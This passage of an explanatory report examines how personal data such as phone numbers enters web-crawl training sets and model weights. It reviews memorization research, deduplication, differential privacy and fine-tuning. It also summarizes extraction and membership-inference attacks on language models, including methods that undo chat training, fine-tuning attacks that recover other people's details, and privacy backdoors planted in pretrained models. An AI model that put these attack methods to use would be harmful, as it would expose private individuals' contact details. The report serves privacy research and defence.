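Developers often train on the same web data, so a stray phone number in that data could reach more than one model. Baack reviewed 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 (64%) had used filtered Common Crawl data in pretraining. The share may be higher, because some developers disclosed too little to tell. Common Crawl still cites this figure in 2026, so a newer count may not exist, but *Common Corpus* (2025) describes large-scale processing of web data, with Common Crawl as the example, as standard for nearly all language models to date.

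Most of the developers in Baack's review reused a filtered version of the crawl that someone else had published, such as C4. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* counts more than 50 such datasets, with tens of millions of downloads. By the time of the audit, users had also downloaded the image dataset CommonPool and its related subsets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024 alone. It is unclear whether any popular commercial product was trained on CommonPool, but LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that overlaps with it substantially, was used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

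This sharing is the first source of amplification. A single page can enter the training data of dozens of models whose developers have never heard of the site. It can also enter one training set several times, because about half the addresses in each Common Crawl crawl were also fetched in earlier ones, and developers usually combine several crawls.

However, not every page in Common Crawl ends up in every training set built from it. Google built C4 from a single monthly snapshot, so C4 lacks any page the crawler skipped that month, and each filtered version drops pages by its own rules. Someone whose number was in Common Crawl in 2019 could not conclude that all 30 models had trained on it. Even if a number is in a training set, it can reach someone who might misuse it only if the model memorizes it or somebody reads the data.

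People can sometimes search the data directly. LAION offered a tool for searching LAION-5B for images by typing a description, partly so that people could find their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that the tool worked equally well for gathering information about someone else. The website is offline, but users can still run the code on their own computers. A dataset can therefore make personal data easier to find before anyone trains a model on it.

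Copies of personal data can also stay online after the original is deleted. One social security number in the audit came from a military document that a social media account under the same name had apparently uploaded. The image in CommonPool came from a different hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have kept it out of the dataset.

CommonPool contains links to images, and some of those links stop working over time. When Hong and colleagues fetched their sample, 21.4% of the image links failed, although all had worked two years earlier. Some of the pages were gone, and some websites now refused the download. Anyone who downloads CommonPool today will not get those images, but earlier users may still have them. The captions, including any names in them, remain in the table that everyone downloads.

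Personal data is harder to remove from text archives. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's director, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organization cannot edit its archive files after publishing them without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but they remain in the old files. Southern (2026), in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, reports that in June 2026 the trade group Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members and delete protected material from existing datasets. Publishers own the content in dispute and have lawyers to pursue it, while a private person whose phone number is in the same files faces the same technical obstacle alone.

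### What filters catch and miss

Some developers remove personal data before training. *KLUE* (2021), a project that built tests and pretrained models for Korean, used different methods depending on the amount of text. For the tests, annotators read the sentences, and the project discarded any in which they reported personal data. The pretraining text was far too long for that, so the researchers replaced 16 types of personal data that regular expressions could detect. They replaced only these because they had found that removing personal data lowers performance somewhat.

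Regular expressions work well on data with a rigid format. In most of the collections that Elazar and colleagues searched, more than 90% of the matches for email addresses were real. Phone numbers are harder to detect because many other things are strings of digits. In LAION-2B-en, only 7% of the matches were phone numbers, so a filter that deleted every match would have mostly deleted other text. These percentages don't measure how many real numbers the patterns missed, for example because someone had spelled out the digits to avoid spam.

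Other data has no fixed format. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* calls passwords "notoriously difficult to detect with conventional programming approaches", since a password can be any string and can be recognized only from the surrounding code. GitHub has used a language model to look for passwords in its customers' code since 2024. The same approach might improve the filtering of training data, though running a model over trillions of words takes much more computation than matching patterns. Even a good model would struggle with text such as Bob's messages about Alice's divorce, which contain no number or address. CommonPool's makers blurred faces but did not try to remove even the easy cases, such as email addresses and social security numbers.

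Some developers avoid the problem of consent by using text that is in the public domain or openly licensed by its owners. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is an eight-terabyte collection of such text. It can still contain personal data about people who had no say in the licensing. For example, a programmer might openly license code that has a colleague's email address in a comment.

Websites can also opt out with robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. Common Crawl obeys it, and *The Common Pile* notes a sharp rise in the number of sites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, before that rise. Its download script doesn't check robots.txt either, although it skips images that carry their own opt-out tag. CommonPool's host, Hugging Face, offers a tool for finding and removing one's data, but people would only think to use it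 if they knew or guessed that they were in the dataset.

Developers seem to lose little by honoring opt-outs. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study that found that excluding sites that had opted out made almost no difference to a model's general knowledge. Opt-outs give individuals little control, though, because the website's owner makes the choice. Peter W. would have needed all six sites that listed his number to block the crawler before its first visit.

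## How personal data gets into a model's weights

Nobody can recover most of the phone numbers in a training set from the finished model. The chance of recovering a number depends on how often it appeared, how large the model is, how much of the surrounding text a user supplies, and whether the model could have guessed the number without having seen it.

### From a page to a retained number

During pretraining, the developer feeds the model text in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. If a batch includes a page with Peter W.'s phone number, the adjustment makes the model slightly more likely to produce his number after the words that precede it on that page. Later batches contain other pages and other people's numbers, which change the same weights in different directions, so most of the effect of one page wears off. If the number appears again before the effect is gone,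 the next adjustment adds to what is left. The model retains grammar much more easily because nearly every page changes the weights in the same direction.

A small increase in the probability of each token barely improves a model's chance of reproducing a whole string. Take a ten-digit number in which each digit is one token. A model that has learned only that some digit comes next gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, so it produces the whole number once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.5, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.9 it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 0.99, 90% of the time. The example is idealized, but it shows why the chance of recovery can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply.

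Large models can leak training data even when they barely overfit, meaning that they do not perform much better on their training text than on new text. Many researchers once thought that the lack of overfitting would prevent leaks. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on other text, although OpenAI had run through the data roughly 12 times. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, that figure is an average, and a few passages can have an unusually low loss without affecting it much.

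### The GPT-2 experiment

To find such passages, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, without targeting any particular person. They generated 200,000 with no prompt, 200,000 with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens to vary the openings, and 200,000 from prompts of five to ten tokens taken from unrelated web pages.

They could not read all 600,000 samples, so they ranked them by six measures of how likely each was to contain memorized text. The simplest was perplexity, which is exp(L/n), where L is the total loss on the sample and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Selecting for low perplexity alone mostly turned up text such as software licenses, which occur thousands of times in the training data, and samples that repeated one phrase.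 They got better results by comparing GPT-2 with something that had memorized less, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or a file-compression program. If GPT-2 easily predicts a string that the compression program can hardly shorten, the string probably came from the training data.

The researchers generated text in three ways and ranked each set by six measures, which gave 18 lists. They picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list, searched the web for exact matches, and had OpenAI check the results against the training set. Of these 1,800 samples, 604 contained memorized text.

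Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, checked 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 were. Those 604 are 0.1% of all the samples, but the true rate could be higher because nobody checked the other 598,200. The researchers call the 0.1% figure "an extremely loose lower bound". The 604 are also about a third of the checked samples, but that rate is far too high for ordinary output because those samples were chosen for looking memorized. The experiment shows that memorized text can be extracted from GPT-2, but it doesn't measure how often the model leaks it.

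Most of the 604 samples were harmless, such as news reports, error logs and license terms. Excluding news reports, 46 samples included people's names. Contact details appeared in 32 samples, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. One sample contained the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

Carlini and colleagues roughly tested how repetition affects memorization, using a web page in GPT-2's training data that repeated some Reddit links many times. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of such a link and generated 10,000 continuations. The full model produced every link that appeared at least 33 times on the page and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with about a twelfth as many parameters, produced none. When the researchers supplied the random characters that identified each link and used a more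 thorough search, the smallest version completed only the link that appeared 359 times. The test involved 13 links on one page, so 33 is not a general threshold.

### Repetition, model size and context

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced these rough tests with systematic ones. The researchers studied the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were easier to test than GPT-2 because their training set, The Pile, is public. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage they took from The Pile, and counted the passage as extractable if the model completed it exactly. They deliberately included many passages that The Pile repeats, so their percentages show trends but don't measure the share of all text that a model memorizes.

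All three trends were roughly log-linear, meaning that multiplying the cause by a fixed factor added about the same number of percentage points to the share of extractable passages. For model size, the relation was approximately

extractable share (%) = a + 19 · log₁₀(number of parameters),

where a is a constant. A tenfold increase in size therefore added 19 percentage points, and a doubling added about 6. Repetition had a similar effect across passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times. Context, the text that the user supplies before the model continues, also mattered. With 50 tokens of context, the largest model completed 33% of the passages, and with 450 it completed 65%.

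How much memorized text GPT-2 reproduced depended heavily on the prompt. Given the first six digits of pi, it continued correctly for 25 digits, but when the prompt also named the number, it continued correctly for 799. The same weights can therefore appear to have retained very little or a great deal. Failing to get a personal detail from a model with one question does not show that the model cannot produce it.

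A correct completion doesn't prove memorization, because a model can complete some predictable text without having memorized it. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave passages from GPT-Neo's training data to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Some personal data is predictable too. Anyone who knows an employee's name and the company's email format can guess their email address, but not their phone number.

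In 2022 the researchers expected memorization to get worse as models grew, unless developers acted to prevent it. Their own results showed that size was not the only factor. The OPT models, trained on deduplicated data that only partly overlapped with The Pile, showed the same trends but memorized far less. Even the 66-billion-parameter version completed fewer passages from The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or the different mix of text. More recently, Google found that memorization had declined over successive ordinary Gemma models, which *VaultGemma* attributes to changes in their design and training.

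Most of the passages in the 2022 tests were not personal data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured the effect of repetition on real email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron emails, which are part of The Pile. They collected 315,000 outputs from seven models trained on The Pile, with 70 million to 6 billion parameters. Some prompts contained only generic text, and others used the opening words of real training emails. The researchers then checked the outputs against 86,689 addresses and 27,262 phone numbers known to be in the training data. The table shows the share of these addresses and numbers that at least one model produced at least once.

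| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Suppose a training set contains the email addresses of 1,000 people, 900 of which appear once and 100 of which appear at least 50 times. At these rates, an attacker would recover about 1.5 addresses from the first group (900 × 3/1,806) and about 27 from the second (100 × 1,191/4,422). The second group, a tenth of the people, accounts for about 95% of the leaks. An address can easily reach 50 copies without anyone publishing it 50 times, because an email signature is included in every message and repeated in every quoted reply.

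The rates hardly change up to 13 copies and then climb steeply, which fits the idealized phone number better than it fits a log-linear trend. They combine 63 runs of 5,000 prompts each, so they are not the odds for a single prompt. Enron is also only one company, and addresses that appear often may differ in other ways from those that appear once. If all six pages with Peter W.'s number were in GPT-2's training set and the same rates applied, the chance of recovering it would have been about 3%. Carlini and colleagues found him because they searched through everything GPT-2 produced, and a typical person on six web pages is less exposed than his case suggests.

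Model size also made a large difference here. Among four models that differed only in size, the one with 1.4 billion parameters produced 263 real addresses per run in response to generic prompts, while one about a ninth as large produced six. Context helped less than it did in 2022. Prompting the largest model with the opening words of real emails recovered 413 addresses, only slightly more than the 374 recovered with generic prompts. The difference was greater for phone numbers, which are harder to guess from a pattern, with 180 recovered compared with 76.

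Many earlier tests counted anything that looked like an address. When Makhlouf and colleagues repeated one of these tests, a model produced an average of 1,632 different address-like strings per run, of which only 27 were on their list. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere in The Pile, but counting every plausible string can still exaggerate a leak many times over.

### Experiments with invented people

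The Enron results can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of other differences between addresses. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of repetition by pretraining models on text to which they had added biographies of fictional people. Each biography included details such as a birth date, a university, an email address and a random identification code. The researchers chose at random which biographies to leave out and which to insert 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text.

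Wei and colleagues could barely detect biographies that had been inserted only once. They used membership inference to try to tell inserted biographies from omitted ones, and scored the test by how often it ranked an inserted biography above an omitted one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the smaller model trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple test based on the loss scored 0.51 for biographies inserted once, 0.70 for 16 copies, 0.93 for 64 and 1.0 for 256.

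The amount of other text mattered as much as the number of copies. Models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized less than models trained on 100 billion tokens with the same insertions, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. The risk from 16 copies of a detail, for example, is therefore hard to judge without knowing the size of the training set. Commercial models train on far more text (15 trillion tokens for Llama 3), which should lower the risk for any one detail. But the models themselves are often much larger too, which should raise it, and these experiments do not show which effect is stronger at that scale.

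Timing also mattered. When the researchers inserted the biographies and other test passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. It retained more when the passages appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout training. Two people whose numbers appear equally often can therefore face different risks, depending on how the developer shuffled the pages.

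Leakage also depends heavily on what an attacker already knows. With 16 copies in the smaller training set, the 8-billion-parameter model filled in a missing detail almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name. It could reproduce the identification codes when given the text that came before them, but not from a name alone. Someone who has the rest of the biography verbatim has probably already found the page, so the name-only result is more relevant to amplification.

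Real people's details usually appear in differently worded sources, such as a staff directory, a conference program and a local news story, rather than in 16 identical copies of one page. Wei and colleagues imitated this by training models on paraphrases of each biography. At high repetition, the larger model identified the correct details from a name alone more accurately when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies. This suggests that varied mentions help a model learn facts about a person, whereas identical ones mainly teach it the passage. However, even with paraphrases, the smaller model could not write out the details from a name, so the effect depends on model size and on the test.

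### Testing what a model associates with a name

ProPILE, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets people check what a model associates with their name by supplying some of their personal details and testing whether the model can provide a missing one. A developer with access to the model's weights can run a stronger test by using known examples to train an artificial prompt that draws out more personal data. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that ProPILE covers only five types of data (email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, family relationships and affiliations) and that Kim and colleagues evaluated it on only one model, OPT-1.3B.

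Staufer built a broader test, WikiMem, from facts about people in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. It does not ask the model to write an answer. Instead it takes a sentence such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist", replaces the true value with 100 false ones, such as "nurse" or "carpenter", and compares how probable the model finds each version. Some professions are more common than others, so the score corrects for that by also trying scrambled versions of the name. With the settings Staufer used, it simplifies to

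s(h, v) = average of N(h′, v) − N(h, v),

where h is the person, v is the value, h′ is a scrambled name such as "Enaj Doe", and N is the model's loss on the sentence. A high score means that the real name makes the value much more probable. If a true value scores higher than all the false ones, Staufer counts the fact as memorized for that wording.

The test covered 15 models and 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. It used five facts about each person (occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship) and 11 wordings of each fact. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others, while guessing would score about 1%. Every model scored higher for well-known people. The scores depend on how consistently a model recalls a fact across wordings. If one successful wording out of 11 were enough,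 the same Llama model would count as having memorized more than 80% of the facts about the well-known group.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Memorization rose from the smallest models to the middle-sized ones and then leveled off. For lesser-known people, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 18.7%, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter version. The strength of the associations, measured by how far the true value outscored its closest alternative, generally continued to rise with size. Staufer concludes that larger models may encode facts with greater certainty rather than memorize more of them.

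WikiMem's results support the link between repetition and memorization, but they are weaker evidence about private citizens, because even the lesser-known people it covers have Wikidata entries and most people do not. The facts it tests are also easier to guess than a phone number. Wei and colleagues found that models that had never seen their fictional biographies could sometimes infer a nationality from a name, and scrambling a name may remove the clue that makes this possible. Some of what WikiMem counts as memorization could therefore be good guessing. An accurate guess about someone's citizenship can still be unwelcome, but deleting a page about them would not prevent it, because the guess does not come from that page.

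### When one person's data exposes another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, show that a person's privacy risk can depend on who else is in the training data as well as on their own pages. They inserted email addresses from Enron into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned existing models, mainly GPT-2, on the result. They then prompted each model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted the inserted addresses in its output.

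In one experiment, researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. The model trained on half of them produced 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of them produced 283, about five times as many from twice the data. The last model also produced more than seven times as many addresses from the original 10% as the first model had, even though those people's own data had not changed.

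Removing some people's addresses from the training data also exposed other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that a model had produced, retrained it from the same starting point, and ran the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. They had to repeat this four times before the prompts produced no new addresses. Because retraining is partly random, they also trained five new models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had been close to recoverable from the start, since the original model already predicted them better than addresses that never appeared.

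An address could also become recoverable some time after the model trained on it, when later text shared fragments with it, such as the same first name. In one test the researchers found 177 such addresses. When they repeated the relevant part of training without the overlapping text, all but 10 stopped appearing. Training on one person's address can apparently help a model complete the address of another person with the same first name.

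These experiments fine-tuned models on small datasets full of similar addresses, so effects this large are unlikely to carry over directly to pretraining on trillions of tokens. But the results do weaken two common assurances. A developer who finds that a model does not reveal a certain address has learned little about whether the next version will, even if its training data includes nothing new about that person. Deleting one person's data on request may also make someone else's address easier to extract.

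### Removing duplicates

Repetition drives memorization, so developers can reduce memorization by deduplicating the training set. A program finds identical or nearly identical pages and keeps one, or deletes long strings that occur more than once. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on C4, the filtered web collection, with and without deduplication. Among passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, deduplication cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that the program missed enough near-copies of these passages for the model to memorize them anyway, because searching hundreds of gigabytes requires shortcuts.

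Deduplication also removes repeated documents more reliably than repeated details about a person. OpenAI removed duplicate pages from GPT-2's training set, but links repeated within a single page remained. A stricter method, used on C4, deleted repeated strings of 50 tokens, but a phone number is much shorter than that. If six pages give Peter W.'s phone number but are worded differently, a deduplication program will probably keep all six. Those pages would resemble the paraphrased biographies from which the larger Hubble model could identify details by name.

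Developers also sometimes repeat text on purpose. *VaultGemma* reports that Google sampled documents from better sources more often, including a single document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. A person mentioned on a high-quality page may therefore appear more often in training than on the web.

Wei and colleagues also recommend training on more text and putting sensitive data early in training so that the model forgets it. The first measure takes little extra effort for developers who want more data anyway, although a larger collection also brings in details about more people. The second is harder to use because a developer has to identify the sensitive data first, and could then usually just delete it. It might still help with text that is too useful to remove but likely to contain personal details, such as posts on public forums.

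### Pretraining with differential privacy

Differentially private pretraining does not require the developer to find the sensitive data. It adds noise during training, which mostly hides a phone number that appears in a few sequences but leaves patterns that many sequences share. To keep the noise from obscuring the shared patterns too, Google averaged about 518,000 sequences at each step when it trained VaultGemma, using 2,048 specialized chips.

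Google's tests detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but the model lost more in some abilities than in others. *VaultGemma* reports that, compared with the unprotected Gemma model of the same size, the score fell from 49 to 46 on a test of social common sense and from 61 to 39 on a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. The largest drop was in factual recall, on TriviaQA. VaultGemma also uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, so the privacy protection may not account for the whole difference.

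It makes sense that factual recall suffers most, because differentially private training treats a drug's rare side effect the same way it treats Peter W.'s phone number. Each appears in only a few sequences. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* confirms that a fact must recur several times before a model trained this way learns it. Under the strictest privacy settings, models did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

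The noise that differential privacy adds during training spreads a model's probability across more possible next words, including false ones. As a result, models trained this way made more false statements rather than just leaving out what they had failed to learn. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles, including some about recent AI systems, and had it write its own articles on the same subjects. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims about the AI systems were correct. The figure fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, which was no better than the 32.9% it scored before fine-tuning. A model trained with differential privacy is much less likely to reveal a real person's phone number, but it may still make up a number, which could belong to someone else.

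## What passes on when other models are built from a pretrained one

Suppose a pretrained model has memorized Peter W.'s phone number. Only people who use that model can get the number from it, unless the number also passes into models built from it. Tramèr and colleagues' claim about amplification depends heavily on this transfer, because few products run on a raw pretrained model. Most run on a derived model, which a developer makes by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling it into a smaller one, merging it with others or compressing it. These operations affect memorized text in different ways.

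### What fine-tuning changes in the weights

In symbols, the weights after fine-tuning are

θ_ft = θ_pre + τ,

where θ_pre stands for the pretrained weights and τ for the sum of all the adjustments. The loss on the new dataset does not reward the model for losing a phone number it learned earlier. The number fades only if adjustments made for other reasons happen to disturb the weights that produce it. In a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. Anyone who has those additions as a separate file can remove them and get the original model back.

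A model can also retain something it has stopped producing. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tested this with an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. They pretrained models on the language, then deleted half of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on text that followed the rest. The models soon almost stopped using the deleted rules, but they still interpreted them correctly in prompts for a long time afterwards. Their internal representations of those rules began to decay only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

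The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, affects the two kinds of forgetting differently. The time until the models stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the rate. If the rate is halved, it therefore takes about twice as many steps to change what the model does and four times as many for the representation to decay. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap when they fine-tuned a bilingual model on one of its languages. However, a grammar rule shapes a large share of the training text, while a phone number may appear on only six pages, so the experiments explain how personal data could survive fine-tuning but don't measure how often it does.

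Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, measured how much memorized training data survives fine-tuning in StarCoder2, a family of coding models with public training data. They picked 1,000 passages of Java code, each with more than three duplicates in that data. Given the first 250 tokens of a passage, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 50 exactly 54.9% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 20,000 other Java files, that rate fell to 23.5%.

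Most of the drop came in the first pass through the new files. With 100-token prompts, the same model went from 45.5% to 14.5% after one pass and was at 15.5% after three. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 39.5% to 1.5% after the first pass, then rose to 11.6%, although the new files did not contain the test passages. It had probably kept some of those passages in its weights throughout, but it may also have guessed more of them as it got better at Java.

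How much memorized text survived fine-tuning also depended on the type of text. The largest model completed 94 license notices before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while for dictionaries and similar blocks of data the count fell only from 133 to 47. Salerno and colleagues noticed many names and email addresses among the memorized passages, but their categories do not separate personal data from the rest, so it is unknown how much of that data survived.

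Studies disagree on how model size affects forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) finds that forgetting is worse in small models and with large fine-tuning datasets, which suggests that a large model fine-tuned on little data retains the most. But it measures average loss on pretraining text, and memorized passages may behave differently. Salerno and colleagues found a similar drop in all three model sizes they tested, from 3 to 15 billion parameters.

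### Pretraining data and fine-tuning data

A clinic might fine-tune a public model on messages from its patients. If the finished model outputs Peter W.'s phone number, it has leaked pretraining data that the clinic never saw, but if it outputs a patient's diagnosis, it has leaked the clinic's own data. Researchers often study leaks of fine-tuning data, and people sometimes cite the results as evidence about leaks of pretraining data. Only leaks of pretraining data are relevant to whether training on web data amplifies exposure.

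A fine-tuned model can reproduce its pretraining data and its fine-tuning data at very different rates. After three passes of fine-tuning, the largest StarCoder2 model completed 60.9% of passages that occurred more than three times in the fine-tuning files, compared with 15.5% of the pretraining passages. It had already completed 30% of those fine-tuning passages before it trained on them, perhaps because Java code is so repetitive. After fine-tuning, it completed 7.5% of the passages that occurred only once in the fine-tuning files.

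Several recent papers concern only data used for training after pretraining. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies leaks from small, private collections of user conversations and explicitly distinguishes them from leaks of pretraining data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes how to recover text resembling the examples that developers used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, by prompting the model with formatting markers introduced only at that stage. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who tampers with a pretrained model before releasing it can create a "privacy backdoor", which makes the model leak more of the data that others later use to fine-tune it.

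### Detecting pretraining data through a fine-tuned model

*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines what an attacker can learn about pretraining data without access to the pretrained model. For example, a company might train a model on a private collection of web data and let customers use only fine-tuned versions of it. The attacker already has a record, such as a photograph, and wants to know whether the collection included it.

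Ordinary membership inference checks how confident a model is in a record's correct label, but a fine-tuned model may no longer offer that label. Abascal and colleagues therefore looked for effects on the labels that remain. In one test, the fine-tuned models could not answer "dugong", the name of a sea mammal. If pretraining had included a particular photograph of a dugong, the models were more confident in labeling that photograph "elephant" or "platypus", while their confidence in "scissors" hardly changed.

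To learn such patterns, the attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the record in their pretraining data and some without. The attacker fine-tunes each one on data like the target's, shows it the record, and notes its confidence score for every label. A separate classifier then learns which sets of scores indicate that the record was included. Finally, the attacker shows the record to the real target and gives the target's scores to the classifier. For the image tests, Abascal and colleagues pretrained 129 models on random halves of a dataset, used one as the target and attacked it with the other 128, then repeated this with other targets.

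The results give the percentage of members the attack found when it wrongly flagged only 0.1% or 1% of non-members. Random guessing would find 0.1% and 1% of members, respectively.

| Pretraining data | Fine-tuning task | Weights changed | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | Recognizing objects | Last layer | 20.7% | 41.5% |
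| Tiny ImageNet photographs | Recognizing objects | Last three layers (96% of weights) | 7.7% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Same photographs, broader categories | Last layer | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Recognizing pet breeds | All layers | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | Sorting encyclopedia entries by topic | Last third | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | Sorting questions by topic | Last third | 2.6% | 4.2% |

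The TMI attack worked best when fine-tuning left most weights unchanged and the new task resembled the old one. Even then, it found considerably fewer members than an attacker who could query the pretrained Tiny ImageNet model directly, who found 37.2% at a 0.1% false positive rate. In the pet test, where every weight changed and the task was unrelated, TMI did only slightly better than guessing.

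The language tests were less controlled because Abascal and colleagues could not afford to pretrain language models with and without a given passage. They instead used one public model, Transformer-XL, and compared passages from inside and outside its known training set. Transformer-XL has 283 million parameters, about a fifth as many as GPT-2.

They also fine-tuned the image models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one fine-tuning record can affect the result but gives no guarantee for the pretraining data. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only the last layer. In the test with broader CIFAR-100 categories, a strict setting of ε = 0.5 lowered the attack's success at 0.1% false positives from 5.7% to 3.3%. The researchers attribute this small drop to the model's lower accuracy on its task.

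In a further test, about 1,000 images appeared in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Had the guarantee covered the whole process, the attack's success rate would have obeyed the limit

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · (false positive rate) + δ.

At ε = 0.5 and a 0.1% false positive rate, Abascal and colleagues calculate that an attack should identify at most 0.16% of the images. Their attack, TMI, identified 2.5%, more than 15 times as many. A customer whose messages were also on the web therefore gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests.

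Like any membership inference attack, TMI tests whether a record was in the training data but does not reproduce the record. Someone who already has the page with Peter W.'s phone number might use TMI to find out whether a model was trained on that page, but not to obtain the number. Membership is sensitive in itself when the dataset is, for example, a list of a clinic's patients, but for a page on the open web it reveals little more than that a crawler visited the page.

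The attack is also less useful when few of the records being tested were in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests a million photographs, of which 1,000 were in the training data. At the best rate in the table, the attack would correctly flag 207 and wrongly flag about 999. The attacker also needs numerical confidence scores and, in these tests, detailed knowledge of the model's design and training. TMI is good evidence that traces of individual records reach derived models, but it leaves open whether attackers can extract those records through the fine-tuned model.

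### Recovering text that a model no longer produces

Chatbots are the most familiar models built from pretrained ones. Developers take a pretrained model, which continues text, and train it further to answer questions and decline some requests. Standard extraction methods then tend to fail, as Cooper (2026) notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. In 2023, however, researchers found that much of the memorized text was still there. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes how an odd request made the chatbot drop its usual style and output training data, including somebody's real email address and phone number. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of the output consisted of exact copies of training data at least 50 tokens long.

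That rate applies to an attack, not to ordinary conversation, but it shows chat training had suppressed memorized text without removing it. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, later recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models with two methods that undo this training. Tramèr and Carlini are co-authors, so the group is not independent of the original critique. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction was still possible in tests from August and September 2025, despite the companies' safeguards.

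Fine-tuning can bring back suppressed text, including personal data. *The Janus Interface* (2023) showed that when researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, on a small set of real people's details, the models revealed details about other people from their earlier training. This recovered far more than prompting alone. At the time, the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Microsoft did not block this technique.

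The attack required genuine personal records, which an outsider may not have. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then on Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the pairs. They had each model generate guesses at addresses, kept the ones it assigned the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on those. Across six models with roughly 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, the share of 100 target addresses that the model produced rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

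A control test strengthens the result. The same fine-tuning raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the target addresses, but gave no gain in a matched model that had not. The first model had therefore retained information about the addresses that fine-tuning made easier to extract. Much of this information could already be extracted before fine-tuning.

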